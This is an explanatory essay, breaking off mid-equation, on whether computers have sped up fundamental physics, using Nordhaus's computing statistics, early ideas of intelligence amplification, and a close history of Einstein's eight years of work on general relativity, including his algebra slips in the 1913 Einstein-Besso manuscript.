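# Have calculators and computers speeded up Einstein-style fundamental research, and what does the answer say about measuring intelligence amplification?

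## What the question asks

Electronic computers came into use in the 1940s and have since made arithmetic far faster. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) compared machines from the nineteenth century up to 2006 with a person using pencil and paper. He found an improvement of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the measure. Nearly all of it came after 1944, where his statistical test places the break in the trend. Before the Second World War, the best machines were only ten to a hundred times as fast as a person calculating by hand.

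Fundamental theory has not sped up on anything like this scale. Physicists have done a great deal since 1945, working out the quantum theory of light and matter and then, by the mid-1970s, the Standard Model, which covers all the known particles and every force except gravity. But nobody claims that they now discover basic laws even a thousand times faster than in Einstein's day, let alone billions of times. Whether computers have sped up these discoveries at all is open to dispute. The answer bears on how far a tool that is superhuman at one kind of task multiplies the intelligence of the person using it.

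### Einstein-style research

Einstein-style research is work by one person or a few people that changes the basic concepts or laws of a field, mainly by reasoning from known facts. The model examples are Albert Einstein's theories of special relativity, published in 1905, and general relativity, published in 1915.

Special relativity (1905) assumes that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a steady velocity, and that light in empty space travels at one fixed speed whatever the motion of its source. Einstein showed that both can be true only if people in relative motion measure different times and lengths for the same events. The essay *Einstein's Speed* describes the result as a physics in which an object has no absolute speed, only a speed relative to something else. According to the essay, general relativity (1915) came from applying the same requirement to acceleration,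 so that someone shut in a room could not tell whether the room accelerates northward or the rest of the universe accelerates southward. Such a theory has to be a theory of gravity, because an accelerating universe would act on the room through gravity. Einstein took about eight years to get from the first idea of general relativity to its final equations.

Some of Einstein's own work fits the definition less well. The idea that light comes in packets, which PBS's *Einstein* dates to March 1905, changed a basic concept of physics. But of the two papers about molecules it dates to April and May, one explained Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny grains in a liquid. That paper helped to settle an old argument over whether atoms exist by giving experimenters something to measure, which puts it near the edge of the definition.

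Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, uses the board game Go to distinguish answering a given question well from making a breakthrough like Einstein's. In 2016 the program AlphaGo astonished professional players with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Wolf sees that move as a top student's answer to a question already set out in the rules of Go, and thinks such a breakthrough would be closer to inventing the rules.

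Most research is unlike Einstein's. Weather forecasters and oil prospectors know what they are aiming at, and more data and computation bring them closer to it. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement in five areas (chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration) to computing power, so there is little doubt that computers have speeded up work of that sort. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, contrasts fields where thinking makes up nearly all the work, such as pure mathematics, with fields where experiments take a large share, such as drug development and particle physics. Einstein-style research is like pure mathematics in this respect, which makes it a good test of aids to thinking. It is also rare, so any estimate of its pace rests on a handful of cases.

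### What scientists calculated with

A physicist in 1905 with a long calculation to do had printed tables of logarithms and sines, and a slide rule, which multiplies numbers to about three digits by adding lengths on sliding scales. Some had a mechanical calculator. Those with money had assistants, and observatories employed rooms of assistants with the job title "computer".

The machines were a modest help. In a test that the adding-machine company Burroughs published in 1909 to advertise its product, a clerk took nine minutes to add columns of figures by hand and a minute and a half with the machine. Nordhaus also retells a 1946 contest in Tokyo, where a Japanese abacus champion won four of five events against the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan.

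ENIAC, an electronic machine that filled a large room, appeared in the same year. Stored-program computers followed from 1948. They kept their instructions in memory, so they could change jobs without rewiring. The programming language Fortran (1954) let scientists type in something close to ordinary formulas. These tools worked with numbers, but theorists work mostly with symbols. Computer algebra software, which manipulates formulas, arrived in the 1960s. The Dutch physicist Martinus Veltman wrote one of the first such programs, Schoonschip, in 1963 for calculations in particle theory. In 1972 Hewlett-Packard released the HP-35, a pocket calculator that could compute logarithms and sines, and slide rules soon went out of use. Desktop computers spread from the late 1970s. The most recent tools are AI systems that work in ordinary language. Benjamin Jones lists literature reviews, computer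 code, datasets and drafting among the things researchers use AI for.

The table gives Nordhaus's median machine for each period. The unit is a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in eighty.

| Period | Median machine (person = 1) | New to scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Late 19th century | 6 | Keyboard adding machines |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | Desk calculators in large numbers |
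| 1940–1949 | 1,700 | ENIAC, stored-program computers |
| 1950–1959 | 118,000 | Fortran |
| 1960–1969 | 2.9 million | Computer algebra |
| 1970–1979 | 75 million | Pocket calculators |
| 1980–1989 | 150 million | Desktop computers in general use |
| 1990–1999 | 40 billion | The World Wide Web |
| 2000–2006 | 840 billion | Clusters of linked PCs |

The middle column describes the machines in Nordhaus's sample, and a pocket calculator of the 1970s fell far short of 75 million. Estimates for early machines can differ by a factor of three, but the median rose by a factor of about 47 billion between 1900–1939 and 2000–2006, so "billions of times faster" is a fair description of arithmetic since Einstein's best years.

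### Intelligence amplification

Intelligence amplification means using tools to raise what a person can work out or solve, as opposed to building a machine that works alone. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby modelled it on the steam engine in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956). A workman's muscles deliver about a tenth of a horsepower and machinery gives him a thousand, a ratio of ten thousand. Ashby reasoned that a brain-worker with an amplifier of the same ratio would bring an IQ of a million to problems. This ratio is an early amplification factor, a single number for how many times more a person achieves with a tool than without it. The device Ashby went on to sketch would have found solutions by itself once somebody had specified what a solution must look like, so it is closer to a machine that works alone than the name suggests.

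In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) described a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. When Licklider kept a record of his own working hours, he found that such routine work filled most of them. He expected machines to out-think people eventually. He thought the partnership might last ten years or five hundred, but that those years would be the most creative in human history.

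In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a 1962 report for the Stanford Research Institute, the engineer Douglas Engelbart drew up a programme for building such tools. He recounts that people had jokingly suggested calling the goal an "intelligence amplifier". He first rejected the term, then accepted it on the understanding that nobody's native intelligence goes up. The gain is in the whole system of a person, language, physical tools, methods and training.

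An educated adult is therefore already "augmented", in Engelbart's term. Einstein had calculus, printed journals and paper to write on. So any test of a person with and without a tool compares two sets of tools, and the size of the gain depends on which tools the person already had.

### Speed-up and reach

Engelbart's definition of augmentation covers both faster solutions to problems people can already solve and solutions to problems that previously "seemed insoluble". Licklider likewise separated problems that a computer would help people solve faster from problems that people cannot formulate without one. Much of the disagreement over computers in science comes from measuring one kind of gain and discussing the other.

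A tool's speed-up on a task is the time the task takes without the tool divided by the time it takes with it. Reach is the set of problems a person can solve at all. Suppose someone is painting a house. The ground-floor walls take six hours with a brush and two with a roller, so the roller's speed-up is three. A ladder doesn't make those walls faster to paint, so its speed-up there is one, but it lets the painter get to the gable. The ladder's speed-up on the gable is undefined, because the painter can't paint the gable without it. Someone who timed only the ground-floor work would miss the ladder's benefit.

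A large enough speed-up can make new kinds of problem solvable. Benjamin Jones remarks that inverting a single large matrix by hand, the core step in a big statistical analysis, would take his entire lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute. Eighty years contain about 42 million minutes, so one could call this a 42-million-fold speed-up. But nobody would have spent a life on one matrix, so the computer in effect let economists attempt a class of problem they never could before. The figure also doesn't measure how much faster economists come to understand economies, and Jones judges that the field's progress has not improved that dramatically.

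### Why the record matters

Forecasters use the history of past tools to predict what stronger ones will do, because it is the only long record of what happens when people get better instruments for thinking. Benjamin Jones explicitly reasons this way. If calculation had been what held economics back, a gain of many orders of magnitude in computing should have made the field leap ahead. It did not, so he concludes that other steps in the research must set the pace. He therefore expects even an extraordinarily capable AI to speed a field up only modestly if it can do only a minority of the field's research tasks. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes a similar argument about computer chips. A desktop machine now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody must still decide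 which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the method quantitatively, measuring how much of past American growth came from automation and working out what that implies for the coming decades.

The inference has weaknesses. Benjamin Jones's judgment about economics is an impression, though a widely shared one, and nobody can observe how the field would have progressed without computers. His judgment also covers the whole discipline, and most work in economics is nothing like Einstein's. A calculator performs steps that someone else has chosen, so a tool that could also choose the steps might not follow the pattern.

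Forecasters also want to know whether tools improve one another. The 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky opens with Hanson's observation that people use some tools to improve others, and that these chains of improvement can form a loop. Engineers, for example, use computers to design new computer chips. Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about future AI, but the history of calculating machines is one of the few places to check whether such a loop has ever made thinking itself accelerate.

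People hold three views on whether computers have speeded up fundamental research. Some argue that the hard part of Einstein's discoveries was finding the right question and the right concepts, which faster arithmetic barely helps with. Others argue that computers changed fundamental science by letting people compute solutions to equations that nobody can solve by hand, and so find things that reasoning on paper had missed. A third group accepts that the gain is real but argues that it does not compound, because each new tool helps researchers without making them ever faster at producing the next one.

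## The case that calculation was never the hard part

People who hold this view don't dispute Nordhaus's figures. They argue that a calculation only works out what follows from principles somebody has already chosen. It may show that the principles contradict each other or lead to a prediction that measurements rule out, but it doesn't supply replacements. A physicist who could calculate instantly would find out sooner that a theory was bad, but would still have to think of a better one. In their view, this thinking takes up nearly all the time in work like Einstein's, so even a machine that calculates billions of times faster than a person would speed it up very little.

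### Einstein's picture of a discovery

Einstein described discovery in much the same way. In 1952 he sent his friend Maurice Solovine a diagram of how a theory connects with the world, in a letter that the philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin (2025) quotes at length in *Actual Physics, Observation, and Quantum Theory*. E stands for immediate experiences, which are the data, and A for the axioms, the theory's basic principles. S, S′ and S″ are particular statements that a scientist deduces from the axioms and then compares with experience.

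Einstein called only the step from axioms (A) to derived statements (S) logical. He saw "no logical route" from experience (E) to the axioms, just an intuitive connection. He also considered the comparison of S with E to be outside logic, and gave the word "dog" as an example. No proof connects the word with the sights and sounds associated with it, though in practice people make the connection with little doubt.

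Calculation belongs to the step from A to S. For example, Newton's laws are axioms, and with some algebra they imply that a cannonball and a musket ball dropped together will land together. A computer can take this step far faster than a person, and for far more complicated cases than two falling balls, but in Einstein's picture someone has to come up with Newton's laws first.

The facts also don't settle which axioms to choose. According to the *Introduction to Volume 7* of the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, Einstein thought that two theories built on different principles could fit all the evidence equally well. He relied on the theorist's intuition to pick the better one, judging by the simplicity and logical strength of their foundations.

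"Intuition" may make the leap sound more mysterious than it is. Besides deduction and induction, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce recognised a third kind of reasoning, abduction, in which a person meets a surprising fact and proposes a hypothesis that would make it unsurprising. Einstein counted only deduction and induction as logic, so what he called intuition may have been abduction. *Charles Sanders Peirce and the Abduction of Einstein* (2016) centres on this possibility. If the leap does follow rules, a machine might follow them too, and *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) treats whether AI can already do so as an open debate. A calculator, however, only goes from A to S, by deduction.

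Special relativity is a good example. The historian Tilman Sauer (2004), in *Albert Einstein's 1916 Review Article on General Relativity*, describes the 1905 paper as mathematically unsophisticated. Einstein wrote it in the evenings after work at the patent office, with standard elementary calculus, and did not even use the compact vector notation that other physicists already had. Its core is a rethinking of what it means for two events to happen at the same time, so a calculator would have been almost no help.

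General relativity is a harder test because it took eight years and needed difficult mathematics. Einstein's working papers from those years survive, including his wrong turns and arithmetic, so we can ask what held him up at each stage.

### From the equivalence principle to the draft theory

Sauer divides the work into three steps: the equivalence principle in 1907, the right mathematical object for describing gravity in 1912, and the final equations in November 1915.

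In 1907, Einstein was trying to reconcile Newton's gravity, which acts instantly across any distance, with special relativity, which lets nothing travel faster than light. He connected this problem with the old observation that all bodies fall at the same rate. If they do, nobody in a closed room can tell steady gravity from steady acceleration. This equivalence principle let him work out the effects of gravity by imagining an accelerating room instead. He concluded, without much calculation, that light leaving the Sun should shift towards the red, that light rays should bend in a gravitational field, and that energy should have weight.

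He then published little on the subject until 1911. He later recalled that he had "mused incessantly" over gravity between 1909 and 1912 (quoted in Galina Weinstein, *From the Berlin "Entwurf" Field Equations to the Einstein Tensor I*, 2012). His difficulty was that he didn't know what kind of quantity should represent gravity. In Prague he tried a speed of light that changed from place to place. Then he thought about a spinning disk. Measuring rods laid along the rim move lengthwise, so they shrink under special relativity, but rods laid along the diameter don't. More rods therefore fit around the rim, and the measured circumference is more than π times the diameter. The equivalence principle treats the forces on a spinning disk as gravity, so if school geometry fails on the disk, it should fail wherever there is gravity.

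At this point Einstein did lack mathematics. As a student in Zurich he had skipped many of his mathematics lectures and crammed from the notes of a classmate, Marcel Grossmann. In the summer of 1912 he went for help to Grossmann, who was by then a professor of geometry there. According to another classmate, Louis Kollros, he said, "Grossmann, you have to help me, or I shall go crazy!" As Einstein told the story later, he asked Grossmann to look in the library for a suitable geometry, and Grossmann came back the next day with the answer, the geometry of curved spaces that the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann had worked out in the nineteenth century. Others had since built a calculus for it. That October Einstein wrote that he had gained "enormous respect for mathematics", whose subtler parts he had until then considered "pure luxury".

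Mathematics delayed Einstein, but faster arithmetic could not have solved the problem. The geometry he needed had been in print for decades and took a day to find. He had to know that it existed, and before he could ask for it he had to see that gravity was a matter of geometry. A good search engine would have been some use once he had the question. He still had to learn the new methods, and his notebook from that winter shows him doing so.

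In the new theory, the metric is a set of ten numbers at each point of space and time that fixes the distances and times between neighbouring events. Gravity is the way the metric varies from place to place. Einstein still had to find the field equations, the equations for how matter determines the metric. They had to reduce to Newton's law for weak and steady gravity, and they had to conserve energy and momentum. He also wanted them to keep the same form for as many observers as possible, including accelerating and rotating ones.

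*In the Shadow of the Relativity Revolution* (Renn, Schemmel and Wazeck, 2004) reports that Einstein's notebook contains the correct field equations, in the approximate form that holds for weak gravity. He wrote them down in 1912 and then dropped them. In the same notebook, he also wrote down and dropped the equations he would publish on 4 November 1915 as his first replacement for the draft theory.

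His reasons were physical. He expected weak, steady gravity to change only one of the ten numbers, the one that governs the rate of clocks, and to leave space flat. The correct equations make space slightly curved even then. He took this to mean that they could not contain Newton's law, but they do, because the curvature of space has no noticeable effect on slow-moving bodies.

A different obstacle kept Einstein from the equations he would revive in 1915. Janssen and Renn (2004) argue in *Untying the Knot* that it was his use of coordinates. To compare a theory of this kind with Newton's, a physicist picks convenient coordinates. Einstein instead treated each convenient choice as a permanent restriction on the theory, and none of the restrictions he tried allowed for rotating observers. *Why did Einstein Reject the November Tensor in 1912-1913* (2019) reconstructs one attempt, in which his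 condition excluded the real metric of a rotating observer and admitted only one that resembled it. Historians disagree about whether he misunderstood such conditions or had other reasons for using them this way, but neither explanation involves arithmetic.

Einstein then started from Newton's law and the conservation of energy and built equations to fit them, where before he had started from elegant mathematics and checked the physics afterwards. This led to the Entwurf (German for "outline") theory, a faulty draft of general relativity that he and Grossmann published in 1913. It described gravity correctly, using the metric, but its field equations were wrong. They did not keep the same form for all observers, and that August Einstein admitted to the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz that his confidence in them was shaky. Two days later he had an argument that this limitation was unavoidable.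 He soon had another, which historians call the hole argument, that seemed to show that no acceptable field equations could keep the same form for all observers.

The available evidence could not correct Einstein either. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a simpler rival theory of gravity in 1913, and neither theory accounted for the one known anomaly in the motion of the planets. The theories differed on whether gravity bends light, but nobody had measured that yet. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, notes that Einstein objected to Nordström's theory on principle, because it did not explain the forces that appear in rotation as effects of other matter.

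### Two slips in the Einstein-Besso manuscript

The anomaly was in Mercury's orbit. A planet's path round the Sun is an ellipse, and the point closest to the Sun, the perihelion, shifts slightly from one orbit to the next. The pull of the other planets explains more than 500 seconds of arc per century of the shift in Mercury's perihelion, where a second of arc is a 3,600th of a degree. Newton's theory could not explain about 43 more.

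In June 1913 Einstein's friend Michele Besso, an engineer, visited him in Zurich, and the two calculated what the Entwurf theory predicted. Historians learned of this only in the late 1980s, when they obtained a copy of about 50 pages of calculations that Besso's family had kept. The pages contain two mistakes that a machine might have prevented.

The first mistake was in arithmetic. To get the Sun's mass, Einstein multiplied the Earth's volume by its density and by the number of Earths that would weigh as much as the Sun. His figure for the volume was ten times too large, so the Sun's mass was too. The mass is squared in the formula they were using, which made the answer a hundred times too large, at 1821 seconds of arc per century when the theory gives 18. Next to the figure Einstein wrote "independently checked". Janssen and Renn (2021) point out in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion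 of Mercury* that 1821 seconds would have been over three times the combined effect of all the other planets.

A pocket calculator would probably have saved him from this mistake, but it did little harm. The result was so absurd that he almost certainly realised something was wrong. Both men corrected the mass a few pages later, and an exclamation mark beside Besso's correction suggests that Besso found the mistake first. Einstein's next attempt with the right mass contained further slips, and below the wrong answer he wrote the correct one. But the formula was sound, and the prediction of 18 seconds follows from it.

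The second mistake was in algebra, and its consequences are harder to judge. Einstein wanted a theory in which rotation counted as a kind of gravity, so that someone on a merry-go-round, who feels a force pushing outwards, could claim to be at rest in a gravitational field. This requires the metric that a rotating observer sees to satisfy the field equations. On two pages of the manuscript, he checked whether it did.

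Suppose that space is empty and the observer turns slowly at a rate ω. Simple geometry gives the metric. Two of its ten numbers pick up small terms proportional to ω, which produce the sideways force on moving objects in a rotating frame. A third, the one for clocks, picks up a much smaller term proportional to ω², which produces the outward force:

clock number = 1 − ω²(x² + y²)

Here x and y are the position relative to the axis, in units where the speed of light is one. Einstein's test was to put only the two small terms into the field equations, solve for the ω² term, and check it against the geometry. The coefficient of ω²(x² + y²) had to be −1.

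The Entwurf equations fix that coefficient, C, through the Laplacian of the clock number, which is the sum of its second derivatives in each direction. The second derivatives of x² and y² are both 2, so the Laplacian of ω²(x² + y²) is 4ω², and that of the clock number is 4Cω². The equations require this to equal minus the sum of two contributions from the small terms. One is 2ω², and the other, which comes from the energy of the gravitational field itself, is ω². So 4C = −3, and C = −3/4. The theory fails the test because it supplies only three quarters of the outward force.

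Einstein made two errors here that happened to cancel. He doubled the small terms, and because both contributions involve products of two such terms, both came out four times too large, at 8ω² and 4ω². In *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?*, Weinstein (2023) follows the working line by line and finds that Einstein also got the sign of the second contribution wrong. Einstein subtracted 4 from 8 instead of adding, got 4C = −4, and concluded that C = −1. The table shows what the same sum gives with each error separately.

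| Errors in the working | Sum of the contributions | Coefficient C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 1 = 3 | −3/4 |
| Small terms doubled | 8 + 4 = 12 | −3 |
| Sign wrong | 2 − 1 = 1 | −1/4 |
| Both, as in the manuscript | 8 − 4 = 4 | −1 |

Either error alone would have given Einstein a number he didn't want and a reason to check his work, but together they gave him the number he hoped for, and he wrote "stimmt" (correct) beside it. The editorial commentary on the *Einstein and Besso Manuscript* in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein corrects the errors and gets −3/4.

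Einstein found the same figure in September 1915, when he repeated the calculation. On the 30th he wrote to the astronomer Erwin Freundlich that he had come across a contradiction in his theory of gravitation, which gave −3/4 by one route and −1 by the other. He suspected that his Mercury calculation had the same fault. He doubted he could find the error himself, because his mind was in the "same old rut", and asked Freundlich to look for it. Five weeks later he announced new field equations.

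### What perfect algebra could have saved

These dates give a rough upper bound on how long the algebra slip delayed Einstein. The calculation is this report's own, not a historian's. From November 1907 to November 1915 is 96 months. From June 1913, when Besso came to Zurich, to September 1915, when Einstein found the contradiction, is 27 months. Suppose the slip caused that whole delay, so that with perfect algebra Einstein would have gone straight on in June 1913 to what he did in the autumn of 1915. The work would then have taken 69 months instead of 96, a speed-up of 96/69, or about 1.4. A tool that did algebra instantly and without error would have saved the same 27 months and no more. This is a simple case of Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster.

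The slip probably did much less harm than that. It did not lead Einstein into the Entwurf theory. According to the *Chronology* in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, he had finished the paper before 28 May 1913, and he already had his reasons for rejecting the better equations. With a correct answer in June, he would have learned that his new theory had a serious fault, but not that weak gravity curves space or that he was misusing his coordinate conditions. He may also have done the check after June, since he kept the manuscript until early 1914 and may have added to it.

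The same manuscript contained another warning. The theory gave only 18 of Mercury's missing 43 seconds, but Einstein carried on with it. Janssen and Renn consider this perfectly rational, because a prediction of 1800 seconds would have destroyed the theory, whereas 18 was just disappointing and some further effect might have made up the rest. Einstein and Besso tried the Sun's own rotation, but its effect was far too small and had the wrong sign. Weinstein's explanation gives the algebra slip a larger role. The rotation check in which Einstein made the slip uses the same method of approximation as the Mercury calculation, so its false success may have encouraged him to expect that the Mercury figure would turn out right too.

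How much the slip set Einstein back depends mainly on a folded sheet of Besso's notes on their conversations. Besso dated its first page 28 August 1913. According to one note, Einstein's equations do not allow the forces in a rotating frame to be explained by the rotation of the fixed stars. Janssen and Renn take this to mean that Besso told Einstein then that the rotating metric does not satisfy the equations. Renn and colleagues add that Einstein seems to have accepted the conclusion for a while, thought early in 1914 that he had found a general argument against it, and did not listen when Besso questioned the argument. Weinstein agrees that Besso had probably spotted the problem, and allows that it may have briefly shaken Einstein's confidence. But Weinstein finds it most reasonable that Einstein refused to accept the point before 1915, and convinced himself only by redoing the calculation.

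If Janssen and Renn are right, the slip misled him for less than three months, and removing three months from 96 gives a speed-up of 1.03. After August 1913 he would have persisted in the error because he preferred his own general argument to his friend's calculation. Better algebra would then have helped little, since he already had the right result and didn't believe it. If Weinstein is right, the slip may have mattered for the whole 27 months, and the speed-up could be at most 1.4. The memo is too terse to settle this.

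Less ambiguous evidence comes from October 1915. By then Einstein had written down the correct coefficient himself. That month he also discovered that his 1914 proof, which seemed to show that the Entwurf equations were the only possible ones, was worthless because the condition it relied on holds for a whole family of theories. Yet when he explained the mistake to Lorentz, he still defended the old equations as the only choice that contained Newton's law. So two fully exposed mathematical failures were not enough to make him give up the theory.

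According to Janssen and Renn, Einstein changed his mind because of a new definition of the gravitational field. In the Entwurf theory he had represented the field by the rates of change of the metric. In the autumn of 1915 he tried a particular combination of them, the Christoffel symbols, instead. When he made this one substitution in the mathematical framework he had built for the Entwurf theory in 1914, he got the equations he had rejected three years earlier, and this time he could see that they conserved energy and contained Newton's law. In the first paper of November he called his old choice "a fateful prejudice". Renn and colleagues say that between 1913 and 1915 he learned from the wrong theory much of what he needed to recognise the right one, which is another reason not to subtract all 27 months.

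The bound of 1.4, however, covers only mistakes in calculations that Einstein carried out, and faster algebra might also have led him to try calculations that he never attempted. For example, he believed that weak gravity leaves space flat. Janssen and Renn credit his Mercury calculation of November 1915 with freeing him from this belief, and he wrote to Besso that the curved parts of the metric would come as a surprise. If he had worked out Mercury's orbit from the equations in his notebook in the winter of 1912–13, he might have discovered his mistake and reached the right answer then. A computer algebra program would have cut that calculation from several weeks to an afternoon.

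The most generous assumption is that the ability to do unlimited algebra would have taken Einstein straight from Grossmann's help, in August 1912, to the final theory. That would have saved 39 of the 96 months, a speed-up of about 1.7. He would still have needed the other 57 months to work out what sort of thing gravity is. Even to save the 39 months, he would have had to choose to spend an afternoon on equations he thought he had good reason to reject.

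### Hilbert's compliment

In mid-November 1915 Einstein seemed able to calculate extraordinarily fast. He announced his new equations on the 4th, was telling a friend by the 15th that they explained Mercury's motion, and on the 18th presented the full 43 seconds of arc per century to the Prussian Academy of Sciences in Berlin. David Hilbert, a leading mathematician working on the same problem in Göttingen, wrote the next day to congratulate him. "If I could calculate as fast as you can", he joked, the electron would have to surrender to his equations and the hydrogen atom would need a note from home to excuse it.

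Hilbert did not know that Einstein had worked on nearly the same problem with Besso in 1913. Einstein found the Sun's field by successive approximations, Besso derived the equation for the planet's path, and Einstein used it to work out how far the perihelion moves. *Einstein-Besso on the Mercury Perihelion*, by the editors of the Collected Papers, describes the 1913 and 1915 methods as virtually identical. In 1915 Einstein put the new equations into the old procedure, which changed a factor in the formula from 5/4 to 3 and the result from 18 seconds of arc to 43. Janssen and Renn still consider his speed a feat, since the new field had a more complicated form, and they note that the 1915 paper has enough misprints to suggest haste. Einstein did not mention the earlier work to Hilbert, and he did not thank Besso in print.

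Einstein's Mercury calculation took under two weeks if timed from 4 November, but more than two years if timed from Besso's visit, and he spent most of that longer period on other things. Any measurement of how fast a person thinks, with or without a tool, can depend heavily on the starting point chosen.

Hilbert was a far stronger mathematician than Einstein, so he should have found the field equations first if mathematical power had been what the problem needed. Renn and colleagues concluded from their own research that he did not have the equations before Einstein published them. Some accounts say he did, including one they quote by the physicist Kip Thorne, which describes Einstein in autumn 1915 "making mathematical mistake after mistake" while Hilbert reached the right law by an elegant route in a few weeks. Renn and colleagues credit Einstein's success to his long effort to fix the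 flaws in the Entwurf theory, which taught him what the equations had to do physically.

Once Einstein had the right principle, some of the calculation became unnecessary. The final equations keep the same form for every observer, so a rotating observer's metric satisfies them automatically. In July 1916 he told Besso that working through the rotation case therefore no longer held any interest. In 1952 he went further, writing to the physicist Max Born that the theory would be convincing even without the bending of light, the motion of Mercury and the red shift, because it ended the special status older physics gave to unaccelerated observers. Few physicists would go that far. Einstein himself had been greatly excited when his calculation gave the 43 seconds for Mercury, and later said the result had given him heart palpitations.

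### How far one case goes

This evidence concerns one man and one theory, which historians have studied so closely because it succeeded. Nobody can test whether Einstein would have finished in less than eight years with a computer. Physicists who spent as long on theories of gravity that failed left fewer papers for historians to compare. Some of them may have failed because they couldn't do a calculation.

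Einstein also had help from two friends. Grossmann searched the literature for him, and Besso did part of the algebra and found mistakes. In Engelbart's terms, Einstein was already augmented. Weinstein judges that the friends' help was substantial but that the basic ideas were Einstein's. A theorist without such friends might have gained much more than Einstein from a machine that could do some of their work.

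Mercury was also a convenient problem because gravity in the solar system is weak, so successive approximations by hand work well. The astronomer Karl Schwarzschild sent Einstein an exact solution for the field around a single mass within weeks of the November papers, and Einstein was surprised that it was so simple. Other consequences of the same equations, such as what happens when two very dense bodies collide, could not be calculated by hand, so the development of general relativity up to 1915 doesn't show what a theorist might learn from them.

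From the 1920s until he died in 1955, Einstein searched for a unified field theory, a single set of equations for gravity and electromagnetism. He had more regular help with calculation than in 1913, from a series of mathematical assistants that included Walther Mayer, Peter Bergmann and Valentine Bargmann. The search produced several theories, but physicists accepted none of them. Janssen and Renn connect the search with how he had come to remember 1915. He recalled that the elegance of the mathematics had led him to the field equations, and he left out the years of physical reasoning. He used that memory to defend looking for the unified theory by mathematics alone, so the two periods differed in method as well as in help with calculation.

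Einstein's failure to find a unified theory is what one would expect if calculation was never the hard part, because he had more mathematics than before and no new physical idea comparable to the equivalence principle. But his assistants worked by hand, so his failure is weak evidence about what a machine a million times faster might have found. Physicists have also since learned that nature has two more basic forces, which act inside the atomic nucleus and which his equations left out. The theory he wanted may not exist, in which case neither calculation nor intuition could have found it.

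## The case that computers changed fundamental science

Einstein could work without a computer partly because weak gravity suits pencil and paper. People who think computers changed fundamental science point to problems that don't. They argue that if nobody could finish a task without the machine, its speed-up can't be calculated, as with the house painter's gable. In their view, measuring how much faster research now goes therefore understates what computers did.

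Computer runs can lead to new ideas, even though in Einstein's diagram every run goes from the axioms to the statements that follow from them. A consequence of trusted equations can be as surprising as a measurement, and physicists may need a new concept to explain it.

The cases fall into two groups. Some are numerical experiments, in which people run equations that nobody can solve by hand to see how the equations behave. In the others, people already trust a law and use the computer to work out a specific consequence of it.

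Physicists have argued over what counts as a numerical experiment. In the letters published in Physics Today as *Solitons, numerical experiments, and that mysterious lady*, Knox (2008) objected to calling a 1955 study of a vibrating chain the first numerical experiment. Lewis Fry Richardson had published a numerical method of weather forecasting in 1922, and a team had forecast the weather on ENIAC in 1950. The reply was that solving an equation differs from a numerical experiment, in which people ask a physical question about a system simpler than the real one. This distinction depends on what people intended, so some cases are hard to classify.

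### Problems that theorists used to avoid

Many theorists first had serious computing power at Los Alamos, the wartime atomic bomb laboratory in New Mexico. Lewis (2021) writes in *Trinity by the Numbers* that before the 1940s theorists had generally avoided problems that needed heavy computation, because they had few machines and little money. The physicist Nicholas Metropolis, who later directed the building of the laboratory's MANIAC computer, thought habit was also a reason. Lepri, Livi and Ruffo (2023), in *1953*, quote his recollection that theorists had learned to study only linear phenomena and had a "built-in shyness" about everything else.

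In a linear system, pushing twice as hard produces twice the movement, and the effects of two pushes add up. This makes linear equations fairly easy to solve, but much of nature isn't linear.

The bomb designers could not avoid nonlinear equations. They had to know how neutrons would spread through oddly shaped pieces of metal and how a shock wave would crush a ball of plutonium, and they had too little of the metal to rely on tests. So the laboratory set up a group with desk calculators, which eventually had 25 people. Its first supervisor, Mary Frankel, broke each problem into steps that several people could work on at once. In 1944 IBM punched-card machines arrived, and the physicist Richard Feynman raced them against the hand group. The two stayed almost level for two days, until the people doing the hand calculations got tired.

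The machines took three months to finish their first calculation of an imploding bomb. Later calculations took about three weeks, partly because the operators colour-coded the cards and ran two or three problems through the room at once. Lewis credits these calculations with helping the laboratory rule out one bomb design and choose another. ENIAC, which came too late for the war, could do in 30 seconds a calculation that took a person with a calculator 20 hours, making it 2,400 times as fast.

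This history weakens the argument that calculation was never the hard part. If theorists before the war chose problems they could solve on paper, calculation would rarely have been the obstacle in the work they finished, and the problems where it was the obstacle would be missing from the record. Comparing how long discoveries took before and after computers would miss the change in which questions people asked.

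Not everyone avoided long calculations. The English physicist Douglas Hartree spent years between the wars calculating the structure of atoms on a desk machine, with his father as assistant. Having computers did not lead everyone to better questions, either. Feynman said that Stanley Frankel, who ran the punched-card group with a colleague, had caught "the computing disease" and cared more about making the machines do interesting things than about the work at hand. The laboratory moved him to another job.

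### The vibrating chain

In 1952 the physicist Enrico Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam looked for a physics problem that was simple to state but far too long to work out on paper. They chose a row of masses with a spring between each pair of neighbours and the two ends fixed. If the springs are ideal, meaning that their pull is exactly proportional to how far they stretch, the row vibrates like a violin string, with a fundamental mode in which the whole row swings together and higher modes in which it swings in halves, thirds and so on. Energy that starts in one mode stays in that mode.

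Fermi and Ulam made the springs slightly nonlinear. In suitable units, the acceleration of mass number n in one version is

(xₙ₊₁ − 2xₙ + xₙ₋₁) + α[(xₙ₊₁ − xₙ)² − (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)²]

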